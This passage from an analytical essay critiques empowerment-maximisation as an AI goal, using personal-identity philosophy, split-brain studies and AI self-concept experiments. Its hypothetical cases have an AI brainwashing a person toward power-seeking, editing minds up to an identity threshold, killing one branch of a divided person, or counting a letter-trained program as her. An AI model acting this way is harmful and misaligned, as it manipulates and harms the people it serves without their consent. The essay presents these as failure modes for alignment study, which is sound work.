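However, the tests cannot determine which of these agents the AI should empower. If a couple asks an AI to run their home, the intended agent may be the household. If Ann's doctor sets up the same AI to help her recover from an operation, the intended agent is Ann. The heating, the dial and everyone's behaviour could be identical in both cases, so a test that examines only these could not distinguish them. Even if agency is as easy to recognise as Cannell expects, the AI would still need to know whom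 its designers meant it to empower.

The designers would also have to control the choice of variables. If the AI can choose them, it can select a description in which it and Ann share a utility, and the procedure will then merge them. The designers could prevent this by supplying a fixed list that clearly separates Ann's decisions from the AI's, but they would then have done much of the identification themselves.

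Finally, these methods find agents by working out what they want. Kenton and colleagues' procedure identifies a decision by the utility it serves, and MacDermott and colleagues' score requires at least a set of possible goals. An AI that successfully applied the first method to Ann would also learn which variables in its model she cares about for their own sake. This is part of the knowledge of human values that altruistic empowerment was meant to do without, although it is less than a complete utility function, since it might not show how she would weigh those variables against each other in circumstances she has never faced.

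## Following one agent through change

An AI that has identified Ann today still has to locate her in every future it predicts before it can calculate her empowerment there, as Cannell points out in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*.

Suppose the AI looks thirty years ahead. Its forecast contains an old woman who lives in Ann's house and has 2 bits of empowerment, and Ann's daughter, who has 5 bits. It also contains a program that someone trained on Ann's letters and put in charge of a charity, and this program has 12 bits. The formula applies equally well to all three. If the AI's identity criterion identifies the program as Ann, the AI will count the program's 12 bits as hers and conclude that she has an excellent future.

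Cannell expects an altruistic AI to preserve people's identity in much the same way that a selfish AI would preserve its own, because both need a consistent agent to calculate empowerment for. But an altruistic AI can be wrong about who Ann is, because the intended utility function is about her whatever criterion the AI uses to identify her. A selfish AI can hardly make this mistake about itself. If it counts a completely rewritten successor as itself and works for that successor, there is nobody else it was supposed to serve.

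### Bodies, minds and chains of memory

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* separates the question of what it takes for a person to go on existing from the question of how we find out who is who. If a burglar's fingerprints match yours, a court may rightly conclude that you are the burglar, but having your fingerprints is not what makes someone you, since you could lose your fingers and somebody else could have the same prints. An AI that recognises people by face and voice relies on the same kind of evidence. It may be very accurate today and still be unable to identify people in a future where they can change their faces.

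People also ask whether someone is "still the same person" when they mean that she has changed a lot. A friend who says that illness has turned Ann into a different person assumes that Ann still exists and is ill.

According to brute-physical views, Ann is the future being who has her body or is the same living organism. According to psychological-continuity views, she is the future being who inherits her mind, including her memories, beliefs, preferences and ability to reason. Most philosophers who have written on the subject since the early twentieth century hold some psychological view. A few, called anticriterialists, deny that there is any informative rule for identity over time. They accept continuity of body and mind as evidence of survival but think it does not always guarantee survival. If they are right, nobody could write a correct identity criterion for an AI.

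An early psychological view, usually credited to John Locke, holds that Ann is the future person who remembers Ann's experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) retells a counterexample that Thomas Reid published in 1785. A boy of ten steals apples. At forty, as an army officer, he captures an enemy flag and remembers stealing the apples. At eighty, as a retired general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the theft. By Locke's rule, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, but the general is not the boy. That is impossible, because two things that are each identical to a third are identical to each other. An AI using this rule would identify the general as the person it first met if it had met him at forty, but not if it had met him at ten.

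Joseph Butler objected that the rule is also circular. Ann can remember only her own experiences, so we must know that an experience was hers before we can call her impression of it a memory. *Personal Identity* (Parfit, 1971) avoids the circle with a broader concept adapted from Sydney Shoemaker. Someone "q-remembers" an experience if she seems to remember it, somebody had it, and her apparent memory depends on it in the way that memories depend on experiences. An AI could check these conditions without first knowing whose experience it was.

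Parfit also separates two relations that Locke's rule does not distinguish. Psychological connectedness consists of direct links, such as the link between an experience and the memory of it, or between an intention and the act that carries it out. Psychological continuity needs only an overlapping chain of such links. The general is continuous with the boy through the officer, but may have few direct links to the boy. Parfit imagines a long line of beings, each as close to the next as a person is to herself tomorrow. The first is continuous with the last, but may be as distant from it as Parfit was from his own great-great-grandson. He suggests that connectedness is the more important part of survival, though he admits that this would need more argument for real people.

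In that case, survival is a matter of degree. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, compares a person to a nation. Once we know how England's people and political system changed after the Norman Conquest, we don't have to ask whether the old nation really ended, because there is nothing left to discover. If people are like this, an AI with a perfect forecast of Ann's life could not discover the day she stops being Ann, and someone would have to decide where to draw the line.

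### What the AI would follow

The choice of criterion makes little difference while Ann leads an ordinary life. The table shows what happens when her life is not ordinary. "Chain" means that each day of her life is strongly connected with the day before, and "direct" means that the later Ann still has many direct connections with Ann as she is today.

| What happens to Ann | Same organism | Chain | Direct |
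|---|---|---|---|
| She forgets her past but keeps her beliefs, character and skills | Ann | Ann | Ann, to a lesser degree |
| Dementia slowly changes her | Ann | Ann, unless the chain breaks | Eventually not Ann |
| She improves her mind a little every year for centuries | Ann, while the organism lives | Ann | Eventually not Ann |
| A machine destroys her brain while scanning it, then runs the scan as a program | Dead | Ann, if copying preserves a person | Ann, if copying preserves a person |

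Amnesia shows why later psychological views include more than memory. An AI following Locke's rule would treat a woman who had forgotten her past as a new person, even if she still loved the same people and was halfway through the same book. An AI that also counted beliefs, goals and character would still recognise her as the same person and have a reason to help her.

If Ann develops dementia, an AI that identifies Ann with her organism sees her empowerment falling and has a strong reason to look for a cure. An AI that requires direct psychological connections has the same reason at first, because it expects to lose her. Once too few connections remain, it no longer counts the patient as Ann and has no reason to help her.

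Someone in a permanent vegetative state has no empowerment under any of these criteria, but the criteria differ on what would help. Suppose a treatment could wake the patient with none of her old memories, beliefs or traits. An AI that follows the organism would calculate that the treatment restores her empowerment, while one that follows the mind would calculate that it creates a different person and does nothing for her.

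Uploading produces the sharpest disagreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that even philosophers who hold psychological views differ about whether someone could move to another body by having the contents of her brain copied there. A scan could also be run twice, which raises the problem of how to count the copies. Two AIs using the same formula could therefore disagree about whether Ann should upload, a decision she cannot reverse. An AI that follows the organism would expect uploading to reduce her empowerment to zero and would try to prevent it. One that follows the mind and accepts copies might expect 20 bits and urge her to go ahead.

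Cannell suggests that a truly altruistic AI and a selfish one would likely diverge over uploading, with the altruistic AI supporting it and the selfish one probably not. But an altruistic AI that identified each person with their biological organism would also oppose uploading, because it would regard the procedure as killing the people it served.

It would be hard to find out in advance which criterion an AI had learned. According to the encyclopedia, whenever we judge in real life that a person has survived, a living organism has survived too, so training examples from everyday life would fit both criteria. In *Never forget where you came from*, a set of teaching notes on Parfit, Moore and Gottlieb ask why a theory of identity has to handle science fiction if it works for realistic events. That is a reasonable question about people, who rarely meet such cases, but an AI that plans centuries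 ahead may find that the highest-scoring futures are the strange ones and try to bring them about.

### Death and the reward for a loose criterion

Cannell writes that an agent who is about to die has near-zero empowerment. This is true if we count only what she will be able to perceive. If we count effects on the world, a dying woman who can sign either of two wills still has 1 bit of influence over who owns her house next year. But after she dies, she can no longer act, so her empowerment stays at zero.

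This gives an AI that looks far ahead a strong reason to keep her alive, by whatever standard of "alive" its identity criterion supplies. Suppose Ann has 3 bits of empowerment in each of the next fifty years and then dies. With a yearly discount factor of 0.99, her total is

3 × (1 − 0.99⁵⁰)/(1 − 0.99) ≈ 118.5.

If Ann kept 3 bits for ever, the total would be 3/(1 − 0.99) = 300. An AI could gain the extra 181.5 by curing ageing, or by training a program on her letters if its criterion was loose enough to accept the program as Ann. Training the program would take far fewer resources, so a planner that also tried to limit resource use would choose it.

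### Slow change and ordinary growing up

The obvious way to exclude the program is to require that a future system be sufficiently similar to Ann. The result depends on which Ann we compare it with. Imagine that her mind consists of 1,000 memories, beliefs, goals and traits, and that every day new ones replace 20 of them at random. She is then always 98% similar to the person she was the day before. After n days, her similarity to the person she was at the start is, on average,

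0.98ⁿ.

After 100 days this is about 13%. After a year, fewer than one of the original 1,000 items remains, on average.

A test that compares Ann only with how she was yesterday and requires, say, 90% similarity will pass her every day, even when nothing of the original Ann is left. This test resembles Parfit's criterion for being the same person, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as overlapping chains of strong connectedness. It suits a person who changes for her own reasons, since most people want to be free to become very different over a long life. It is much less suitable if an AI can influence which 20 items change each day, because the AI could then lead her anywhere in small steps.

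Suppose instead that the test compares her with the original Ann and requires at least 50% similarity. She passes on day 34, with 50.3%, and fails on day 35, with 49.3%. She changes as much on day 35 as on any other day, but the AI now treats her as gone and her empowerment as zero.

Real people change far more slowly than this. But even someone who kept 99.98% of her mind from one day to the next would have less than 50% of it left after about nine and a half years. An AI that started counting a girl when she was ten would stop when she was nineteen, because she had grown up. The AI would foresee this and have a reason to prevent it. If it could halve the rate at which she changed, perhaps by keeping her away from new friends and ideas, it could count her for nineteen years.

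Updating the reference point every year would let her grow up, but the test would again be a chain of comparisons, only at longer intervals, and she could drift just as far in the end.

Counting items also gives them all equal weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a philosopher who regards being a parent as part of who he is, but not being a cyclist, and notes that someone else with the same properties might feel the opposite. If he gave up cycling and abandoned his children, an item count would show two equal changes. To weight these changes correctly, an AI would have to know what he considered essential to himself, which is a large part of knowing what he values.

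### The gift and the brainwashing

Steven Byrnes described a simple case of this kind in a comment on Cannell's essay. An AI might spend Monday gathering resources, then give them to someone on Tuesday to use for the rest of her life. Or it might spend Monday brainwashing her to be hungrier for power, so that from Tuesday onwards she is better at acquiring resources herself. Byrnes considered the first plan good and the second bad, but could not see how the formula would distinguish them in the way we want.

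Wanting more power does not increase a person's empowerment immediately, because the formula already takes the maximum over everything she could do. It raises her future empowerment because she will gather more power and give up less. Suppose the gift leaves her with 10 bits every year. If the AI instead brainwashes her into wanting more power, she starts with 3 bits and gains one each year until she reaches 20. The gift gives her more power for the first seven years, and the brainwashing gives her more from the ninth year on. An AI with a yearly discount factor of 0.8 would choose the gift, but at 0.9 or above it would choose the brainwashing. Cannell's argument that power can stand in for value needs a discount factor close to 1, where the brainwashing has the greatest advantage.

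Cannell replied that an AI more capable than people would, almost by definition, be better at generating wealth directly than at turning someone into an effective wealth-gatherer. This may well be true, but the AI could both give her the 10 bits on Tuesday and make her want more. If her power then rose from 10 bits to 20, the combination would score higher than the gift alone at every discount factor. The reply succeeds only if changing what she wants would add nothing to what the AI could give her anyway.

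In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell expects an AI to use clever words to steer people towards greater power, and eventually to alter their minds if their minds came to limit what they could control. He thinks such changes would probably be in people's long-term interest because of instrumental convergence. But instrumental convergence implies at most that power will help people achieve the values they already have, not that replacing those values with a desire for power will help achieve them.

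The criteria for identity discussed so far would not prevent the brainwashing. The woman has the same body on Tuesday. If the AI alters only one of the 1,000 items in her mind, she is 99.9% similar to her Monday self, whereas the imaginary Ann is only 98% similar after a day without interference.

### The most powerful thing that still counts as Ann

Charlie Steiner's objection, that identity would be only a constraint on the AI's search for power, applies to any criterion. Suppose the AI can choose among three futures for Ann, and we measure her similarity to her present self on a scale from 0 to 1:

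| Option | Similarity | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her mind alone | 1.0 | 10 bits |
| Change it moderately | 0.9 | 12 bits |
| Change it drastically | 0.6 | 20 bits |

If the criterion requires a similarity of at least 0.95, the AI leaves her mind alone. With a threshold of 0.8, it changes her moderately, and with a threshold of 0.5, drastically. It always chooses the largest change the criterion allows, because in this example every loss of similarity brings more power. If there were options in between, it would change her until she was exactly at the threshold, even if the designers intended the threshold as a safety limit.

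We might follow Parfit and treat survival as a matter of degree, with no threshold. For example, the AI could multiply the power of each future person by her similarity to Ann. The scores are then 10, 10.8 and 12, and the AI changes her drastically. If it multiplies by the square of the similarity instead, the scores are 10, 9.72 and 7.2, and it leaves her alone. Parfit's theory doesn't specify an exponent, so the designers would still have to choose one, and their choice would determine whether the AI changes Ann.

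The AI must also estimate similarity, and a planner tends to favor plans whose similarity it overestimates. Suppose 1,000 plans would each change Ann drastically, with a true similarity of 0.6 and a power of 20 bits. If the AI's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, about 23 of these plans will seem to have a similarity of at least 0.8. Under a threshold of 0.8, the AI would choose one of those 23 over the moderate plan. The more plans it considers, the more likely it is to find one that passes by mistake.

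### How well Cannell's replies hold up

Cannell answered that an AI serving someone's long-term empowerment has no incentive to change that person's long-term values, because power is useful for nearly all of them. He conceded that the AI might want to change her discount factor to match its own, but thought this far less serious than the loss of her goals that Steiner feared. But raising her yearly discount factor from 0.9 to 0.999 would make events fifty years away matter about 185 times as much to her, relative to the present, as they did before. She might stop visiting her father to work on something that would benefit her when she was ninety. The AI would also have an incentive to change some of her long-term values. If she wants to give away her fortune, for example, removing that wish would keep her powerful.

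He also argued that an AI seeking to empower Ann would give her power over the AI itself, so it could not erase the effect of her goals. But if the AI first alters her and then hands over control, the altered woman is in charge, and she may be glad of what it did. This counts as giving power to Ann only if the altered woman is still Ann, which is the point in dispute.

His most practical reply is that an AI would find it easier to do the hard work itself than to improve people's brains, at least until uploading. This is plausible, since living brains are hard to reshape. But he also thinks that after uploading, the AI might prefer to expand people's minds instead of its own, so the protection lasts only as long as minds are hard to edit.

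Finally, Cannell says that any AI must be able to recognise a person's future self, whatever its utility function, and that people are not clear about this either. That is correct, but mistakes are more serious for an AI that maximises empowerment. Suppose an AI mistakes a powerful, friendless machine for the future Ann. If its utility function gives weight to her friendships, it will at least score this outcome lower because the machine has no friends, whereas if the function counts only her empowerment, it will give the outcome a full score.

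In the example with three options, Cannell's conservative model of humanity would amount to a high threshold. But he opens his essay hoping to become posthuman, which for him includes growing more intelligent and perhaps eventually splitting and merging with others. A threshold of 0.95 would rule that out, and it might also rule out growing up. A low threshold would permit his posthuman future, but also many futures he would hate.

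### Which Bob has authority?

Even with a perfect identity criterion, the AI would not know what to do when a person wants different things at different times. Cannell discusses the case of Bob, who wants to live but, after a cosmic ray gives him a tumour, wants to die. Cannell argues that the earlier desire outweighs the later one, and that it should not matter when the ray struck.

If the earlier and later Bob are the same person, it is unclear why his earlier wish should prevail, since people normally have the right to change their minds. If they are different people, the earlier Bob has no more right to decide for the later one than for a stranger. Either way, we need some other reason to side with the earlier Bob.

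In his discussion of promises, Parfit considers a case where you ask a friend never to give you cigarettes, even if you beg for them. She may rightly refuse you later because addiction clouds your judgment, as pain and extreme stress can. But Parfit thinks most of us believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from a promise they made to him. This distinction fits Bob's case well. The tumour distorts his judgment, and even the later Bob would probably accept a cure. The earlier Bob's wishes matter because they are good evidence of what Bob would want with a clear head.

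The date of the accident matters more than Cannell allows. If the ray struck last week, we know what Bob was like without the tumour. If it struck when he was five and he is now fifty, the only Bob without a tumour was a small child, who had no view about how a man of fifty should live. Bob at fifty might still accept a cure, but then his own consent would justify it.

Cannell also considers every possible version of Bob. The happy versions prefer worlds in which they exist, and the suicidal ones prefer worlds in which they do not, so an AI could satisfy them all by bringing about more worlds with happy Bobs and fewer with suicidal ones. He says this can make the suicidal Bob cease to exist without killing him. This argument needs a different identity criterion from the argument about the earlier Bob's desire to live. It works only if the suicidal Bob and the cured Bob are different people,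 since otherwise the suicidal Bob would still exist after the cure, which he did not want. The argument about the desire to live works only if they are the same person, because a cure satisfies the earlier Bob's desire only if he is the man who survives.

Parfit describes a harder case in which no illness impairs anyone's judgment. A young nineteenth-century Russian socialist expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and tells her to regard a husband without his ideals as somebody else. Years later, he has lost his ideals and asks her to consent to revoking it. She might reasonably think she owes loyalty to the young man she married. An AI that maximised her husband's empowerment would help the older man get his land back,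 because a landowner has more options. If he had been greedy in his youth and generous in middle age, the AI would have sided with the young man.

Doctors and families face a similar question when a patient with dementia has previously signed an advance directive, a document that says which treatments she would accept if she could no longer decide. Ott (2009), in *Personal Identity and the Moral Authority of Advance Directives*, considers whether the patient's autonomy, values and integrity, or the duty to do her good, could justify respecting such a document. Gligorov and Vitrano (2011), in *The Impact of Personal Identity on Advance Directives*, argue that earlier wishes may become obsolete when illness has greatly changed a patient's psychology and nobody can restore her autonomy. This would explain why the earlier Bob has authority if surgeons can remove the tumour, while a woman who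 refused all treatment in advance may have less authority over the contented patient she has become.

An AI that maximised empowerment would consider none of this. It would treat the woman's pneumonia as long as its criterion still recognised her, and it would save Bob regardless of what he had wanted before the accident. Suppose the ray strikes a different man who, after careful thought, has wished to die for many years, and the tumour makes him glad to be alive. If earlier wishes outweighed later ones, the AI would have to remove the tumour and let him die, but it would leave the tumour in place. In both cases the AI sides with whichever version of the man wants to live, the earlier one in Bob's case and the later one here.

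## What counts as one agent when minds split, copy or combine

However much Bob changed, there was only one of him at a time. An AI that plans over centuries may also have to forecast people who divide in two, programs that run on many machines at once, and groups that act almost as one agent. It has to decide how many agents there are in such a future before it can calculate anyone's empowerment.

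### Two buttons and one lamp

Ann and Ben each have a button. If each button controls its own lamp, they have 1 bit of empowerment each and 2 bits as a pair, as in the earlier example of two lights, so the total is the same whether we count them as one agent or two.

Now suppose both buttons control the same lamp, which lights only if exactly one of the two people presses. A single agent with both buttons could turn the lamp on or off, so the pair has 1 bit of empowerment. Ann's empowerment depends on what we assume about Ben. If she knows what he will do, she can always get the result she wants, so she has 1 bit. If he tosses a coin, the lamp is equally likely to light whatever she does, so she has 0 bits. If he presses one time in ten, she has about 0.53 bits. The same is true of Ben, so their separate values can add up to anything from 0 to 2 bits while the joint value remains 1 bit.

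This follows from a general rule. If A and B are independent actions and S is the outcome, then

I(A;S) + I(B;S) ≤ I(A,B;S) ≤ I(A;S|B) + I(B;S|A).

The sum on the left treats each person's action as unknown to the other, and the sum on the right treats it as known.

*Perception-action loops of multiple agents* (Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv, 2012) analyses such cases with a model from telecommunications in which two senders share one line. Both arrangements of lamps match examples in the paper. Like the empowerment formula, the model doesn't distinguish two agents with one actuator each from one agent with two.

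Capdepuy and colleagues distinguish the joint capacity of two agents, which allows any pattern of paired actions, from their total capacity, which allows only patterns in which the two choose independently. The difference shows what the agents lose if they can't coordinate. Imagine a lamp that is off, at half brightness or at full brightness, depending on how many of two switches are on. One person working both switches can choose among three results, which gives log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Two people who choose independently can reach at most 1.5 bits, because they produce half brightness too often.

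The difference coordination makes can depend on small physical details. In another example, two agents on a row of tiles can each step left, step right or stay, but can't occupy the same tile. If they start with two empty tiles between them, their capacity is about 3.17 bits with or without coordination. With one empty tile between them, it is 3 bits with coordination and 2.92 without. If they are touching, it is 2.58 bits with coordination and 2.5 without. When the researchers removed the option of staying put, coordination made no difference from any of these positions. They also searched a large space of simple channels and found none in which coordination more than doubled the capacity.

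Anyone who measures agents separately must therefore choose a convention about what the others are doing. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) treats all other agents' actions as noise. In one simulation, a tendon joined two pendulums, and each acted to increase its own empowerment. A much stronger pendulum came to dominate the other, whereas pendulums of similar strength cooperated. If we counted the pair as a single agent, one pendulum's movements would no longer be noise to the other, and there would be no second agent to dominate. The paper also defines an altruistic version, in which an agent maximises the empowerment of another agent that the designer specifies.

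Merging two people into one agent also changes how we classify the influence one has over the other. *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean* (2018), a paper on computer-controlled opponents in games, defines transfer empowerment as one agent's potential influence on what another agent will sense. If Ann can determine whether Ben sees a light, she has 1 bit of transfer empowerment over him. If we count them as one agent, that bit is part of the agent's control over itself.

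### A woman who becomes two

In *Personal Identity*, Parfit discusses an operation that divides a person. Suppose surgeons transplant each half of Ann's brain into a new body, and either half is enough to preserve her memories and character. If only one transplant succeeded, we would say Ann had survived in a new body. If both succeed, there are two women, and each has everything that would have made her Ann if the other had not existed. But they can't both be Ann, because they are two different people, and there is no reason to choose one over the other.

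It seems to follow that Ann has not survived. Parfit thinks it would be absurd for her to fear this result as she fears death, since a success that is good enough once can't become a failure by happening twice. He concludes that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which can branch, rather than identity. He reaches a similar conclusion about the Branch Line, a case in which a copy coexists with the original. As Moore and Gottlieb summarise it, the copy isn't me, but I have just as much reason to care about its future as about my own.

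David Lewis replied in *Survival and Identity* (1976) that we can keep identity if we count people differently. On his view, a person is a whole series of connected stages, and two people can share stages, as two roads can share a stretch before they fork. Anna and Joanna were two people all along and shared one body until the operation. Both survive, and neither has to be identical to the other.

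Robert Nozick instead argued in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that a future person is Ann only if she continues Ann closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. Ann's survival therefore depends partly on who else continues her. If Anna and Joanna continue her equally closely, neither is Ann.

Suppose Ann has 3 bits of empowerment before the operation. Afterwards, Anna will have 10 bits and Joanna 4. The three views give an AI different targets:

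| View | Whom the measure follows | Empowerment after the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit | Both, as continuations of Ann | 10 bits and 4 bits |
| Lewis | Both, as people who already existed | 10 bits and 4 bits |
| Nozick, if they are equally close to Ann | Neither | 0 bits |
| Nozick, if Anna is slightly closer | Anna | 10 bits |

Parfit's view doesn't determine how to combine the two values. If the AI uses the larger one, it has no reason to help Joanna. If it adds them, it may favour dividing people just to raise the total. If it averages them, the score is 7 bits, and the AI can raise it to 10 by killing Joanna.

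On Lewis's view, there were, strictly speaking, already two people before the operation, so an AI that adds up everyone's empowerment would count Ann's 3 bits twice. It could double Ann's contribution to its score for the years before the operation by making sure the operation eventually happens. To avoid this, the AI would need to count people the way Lewis suggested we ordinarily do, treating those who share all their present stages as one.

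Nozick's view is the most dangerous of the three for a planner to use. A tie reduces Ann's empowerment to zero, so the AI has a reason to break it. It could erase a few of Joanna's memories, which would make Anna the closest continuer, and all 10 bits would then count as Ann's. It could also kill Joanna. Nozick was only describing what it takes to be the same person, but an AI that maximises an empowerment score based on his view would bring about the conditions he describes whenever doing so raised the score.

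### One brain, perhaps two agents

The closest real example of such a division is an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres connecting the two halves of the brain. Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and their colleagues asked patients who had had this operation to look at a central point, and briefly showed them a picture to one side of it. A picture on the left reaches the right hemisphere, which usually can't speak. Patients shown one typically said they had seen nothing, yet they could pick out the matching object by touch with their left hand, which the right hemisphere mainly controls.

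Many people concluded that the operation produces two minds. In *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need*, Cannell similarly describes the hemispheres as separate agents that normally coordinate so well that they form one, and says the operation reveals them as two.

Yair Pinto and colleagues challenged the classic account in *Split brain: divided perception but undivided consciousness* (2017). They tested two patients whose scans had confirmed a complete cut. Wherever something appeared in their field of vision, both patients could report it, and they could identify and locate it far more accurately than by guessing, whether they responded with either hand or in words. But they couldn't compare two things shown on opposite sides. Pinto and colleagues concluded that the operation divides perception but leaves a single conscious agent.

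Lukas Volz and Gazzaniga replied that one hemisphere might be passing hints to the other, for example through small movements both can detect, and that each hemisphere has some control over the hand on its own side. Two patients are also too few to represent everyone who has had the operation. In 2020, Edward de Haan and colleagues, including both Pinto and Volz, reviewed the evidence and judged it insufficient to settle whether consciousness remains unified.

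An AI that wants to empower a split-brain patient can sometimes do so without deciding whether she is one agent or two. Suppose a screen shows her a 0 or a 1 on each side, chosen at random. A red button opens a door if the digits match and keeps it shut if they differ, while a green button does the reverse. Someone who can compare the digits can choose whether the door opens, so she has 1 bit of empowerment. If neither hemisphere can find out what the other has seen, either button opens the door half the time, and the patient has 0 bits whether we call her one agent or two. The AI would miscalculate only if it assumed that both hemispheres have access to anything she is shown. It could raise her empowerment to 1 bit by reading both digits aloud.

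In daily life, the two hemispheres share a body, a home and a bank account, so most of what helps one will help the other. Whether they count as one agent or two would matter more if they wanted different things and the AI could give one control at the other's expense.

### Competing parts of one person

A healthy brain also has parts that compete. Cannell suggests that when someone decides whether to buy an expensive meal, two populations of neurons support opposite decisions, one for immediate pleasure and the other for long-term options, and the basal ganglia, deep in the brain, select between them. He accepts that we could regard such parts as sub-agents to some degree.

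If an AI counted the neurons in Ann's brain that favour saving money and those that favour buying a meal as separate agents, it could help one group against the other. Suppose it tracks only the neurons that favour saving. It could increase their control over Ann's spending by suppressing the others. Ann could previously have made either choice, but now she always saves. If we count only decisions she could actually reach, her empowerment over this choice has fallen from 1 bit to 0, although the neurons the AI tracks have gained control.

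Treating Ann as the agent avoids this, and there is good reason to do so: her neurons compete for the use of one body and have no separate means of acting outside it. Cannell proposes estimating empowerment over an agent's whole output, which for Ann would be her actions and not the bids that precede them. But this rule assumes we have already drawn the boundary around Ann. Someone who drew it around the neurons that favour saving could call their bids an output too.

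### When two people act as one

Cannell applies the same idea to companies and other groups. His two agents with identical goals and world models are the extreme case. They would cooperate because they could trust each other fully and because each can gain more empowerment in the pair than alone. In his view, they would then differ no more than two hemispheres of one brain.

The single lamp example shows that shared goals and beliefs may not be enough. Suppose Ann and Ben both want light, know the same things and reason the same way. Then either both press or neither does, and the lamp stays off either way. They need something that distinguishes them, such as a rule that Ann presses and Ben doesn't. A shared world model could include this rule, so Cannell's conclusion may still be right, but it would depend partly on the rule.

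Even perfect coordination doesn't make it safe to measure only the pair's empowerment. If the AI gives Ben both buttons in the two-lamp example, the pair's empowerment stays at 2 bits, because Ben can produce all four patterns, but Ann's falls from 1 bit to 0. Ann loses nothing she wants if they agree about everything the lamps could be used for, but if she likes to read at night and Ben likes to sleep, she loses a great deal that the joint measure doesn't capture.

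Cannell suggests, though he isn't sure it would work, that an AI might handle altruism by computing empowerment for humanity as a single coordinated "mega-agent". This has the same problem. Because it measures joint capacity, it would give a world where people control their own lives the same score as one where a dictator controls everyone's, if the same outcomes were possible in both.

A group's power may not belong to its members. Suppose a manager phones Ann and Ben each morning to say which of them, if either, should press the single lamp's button. The pair's actions determine whether the lamp lights, so an AI that looks only at the pair credits them with 1 bit. But if they always obey, the manager makes the choice. In a related result, Capdepuy and colleagues prove that a common source of information can help two agents coordinate, but once we subtract the information already in that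 source, they can't send more than they could by acting independently. To tell whether a company's employees have gained power, an AI would have to trace where their instructions come from.

### Minds spread across several brains

Cannell's other suggestion for handling altruism is that the true agents are software minds that extend across several brains, and that "brains really aren't the agents of relevance". For example, your brain runs a small simulation of him while you read his essay, and his brain ran a simulation of you while he wrote it. He thinks that when we imagine a conversation with someone, our simulation of that person gets almost as much of the brain's attention as our simulation of ourselves.

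If this is right, part of Ann is in Ben's head, and she deserves some of the credit when he buys her favourite tea without asking. Her empowerment would also stay above zero after she died, because Ben's idea of her would still influence him. An AI could then, strangely, empower Ann by making more people think about her instead of keeping her alive.

Cannell supports the suggestion mainly by analogy. Language models learn by predicting text and can simulate many characters, and he thinks the cortex learns in a similar way. The analogy makes it plausible that people carry detailed models of one another, but Ben's model of Ann might simply be part of what Ben knows.

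An experiment could help separate these possibilities. Suppose Ann is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and Ben, who buys her drink, guesses correctly nine times in ten. Her wishes and his purchases then share about 0.53 bits of information. Now an experimenter persuades Ann to want the other drink and doesn't let Ben find out. If Ben buys what he would have bought anyway, her wish had no direct influence on him, and the 0.53 bits came from what he had learned about her earlier. If she telephones him and he changes his mind, she has influenced him, but ordinary empowerment already counts influence that works through other people.

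Cannell's case would be stronger if the model of Ann in Ben's head adapted its behaviour when the consequences for her changed, even when this worked against Ben's own goals, because the model would then pass the test in *Discovering Agents*. It would also be stronger if treating Ann and Ben as hosts of one shared mind predicted their behaviour better than treating them as two people who know each other well. A brain scan showing that Ben uses the same regions to think about himself and about Ann would be weak evidence, since one calculator can do the accounts of two businesses without merging them.

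The reverse arrangement, in which one physical system supports several minds, is easier to find in machines. *The Pando Problem*, an essay on AI individuality, points out that a language model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, could support both a polite assistant called Claude and a sneaky character called Fraud. The essay compares this to a secret agent who lives under a false identity for decades until it begins to feel real.

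### Counting copies of a program

When programs are only tools, an AI doesn't have to decide how many of them there are. If Ann uses a thousand copies of a digital assistant, the AI can measure how much she influences the world through them. The number matters when a program is the intended agent or part of it. Ann might upload her mind and have it copied, the intended agent might be a company run jointly by people and programs, or the intended utility function might give weight to the interests of AI systems.

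*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, notes that anyone who copies an AI agent must choose whether to copy the weights alone, the weights and the standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far. The agent's weights, instructions and memories may also change over time. If there are two copies, it is unclear which is the original.

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, consider five things that a language model's "I" could refer to: the weights, the process now running, the whole family of related models, the goal the system pursues, or its preferences. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes further candidates from work by Beckmann and Butlin. One is the virtual instance, which is roughly one continuing stream of processing by the same model. Another is the persona, a stable character that corresponds to a region of the model's internal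 states and can appear in many conversations.

Suppose one model is holding two conversations as the same character, and the company then moves one conversation to a newer version of the model with the same goal and preferences:

| Unit of identity | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | One agent | Two agents |
| Running process | Two agents | Two agents, one of them new |
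| Model family | One agent | One agent |
| Goal or preferences | One agent | One agent |
| Virtual instance | Two agents | Two agents, one of them new |
| Persona within one model | One agent | Two agents |

None of these units guarantees the right empowerment. Suppose ten copies of a program each control a lamp. If we count them as one agent, we calculate its empowerment as if it could produce any of 2¹⁰ patterns, which gives 10 bits. If we count them as ten agents with 1 bit each, the total is also 10 bits. But if the copies are identical and always receive the same input, they all switch their lamps on or off together, so they can produce only two patterns and their actual influence is 1 bit. Making more identical copies would raise the calculated score but not the actual influence, which an AI could raise by giving each copy different information.

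A program's own answer about what it is would be poor evidence, as experiments by Hao and Ho show. They trained five language models on 1,200 short dialogues for each of the five conceptions, which produced 25 variants. The dialogues stated what "I" referred to and what would end it, but contained no preferences about what should happen. They then described situations to the models and asked them to choose among several options, usually sampling 64 answers per situation.

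One situation involved another deployment, or running copy, with the same weights, context, goal and preferences. Before the training, the models identified this copy as themselves in fewer than 1% of answers. After it, models trained to identify with their weights did so in 70% of answers, those trained to identify with their goal in 80%, and those trained to identify with their preferences in 83%. Models trained to identify with the running process never did. Models trained to identify with their model family did so in 39% of answers, partly because many of their answers described the two deployments as parts of one self, which the researchers counted as a "no".

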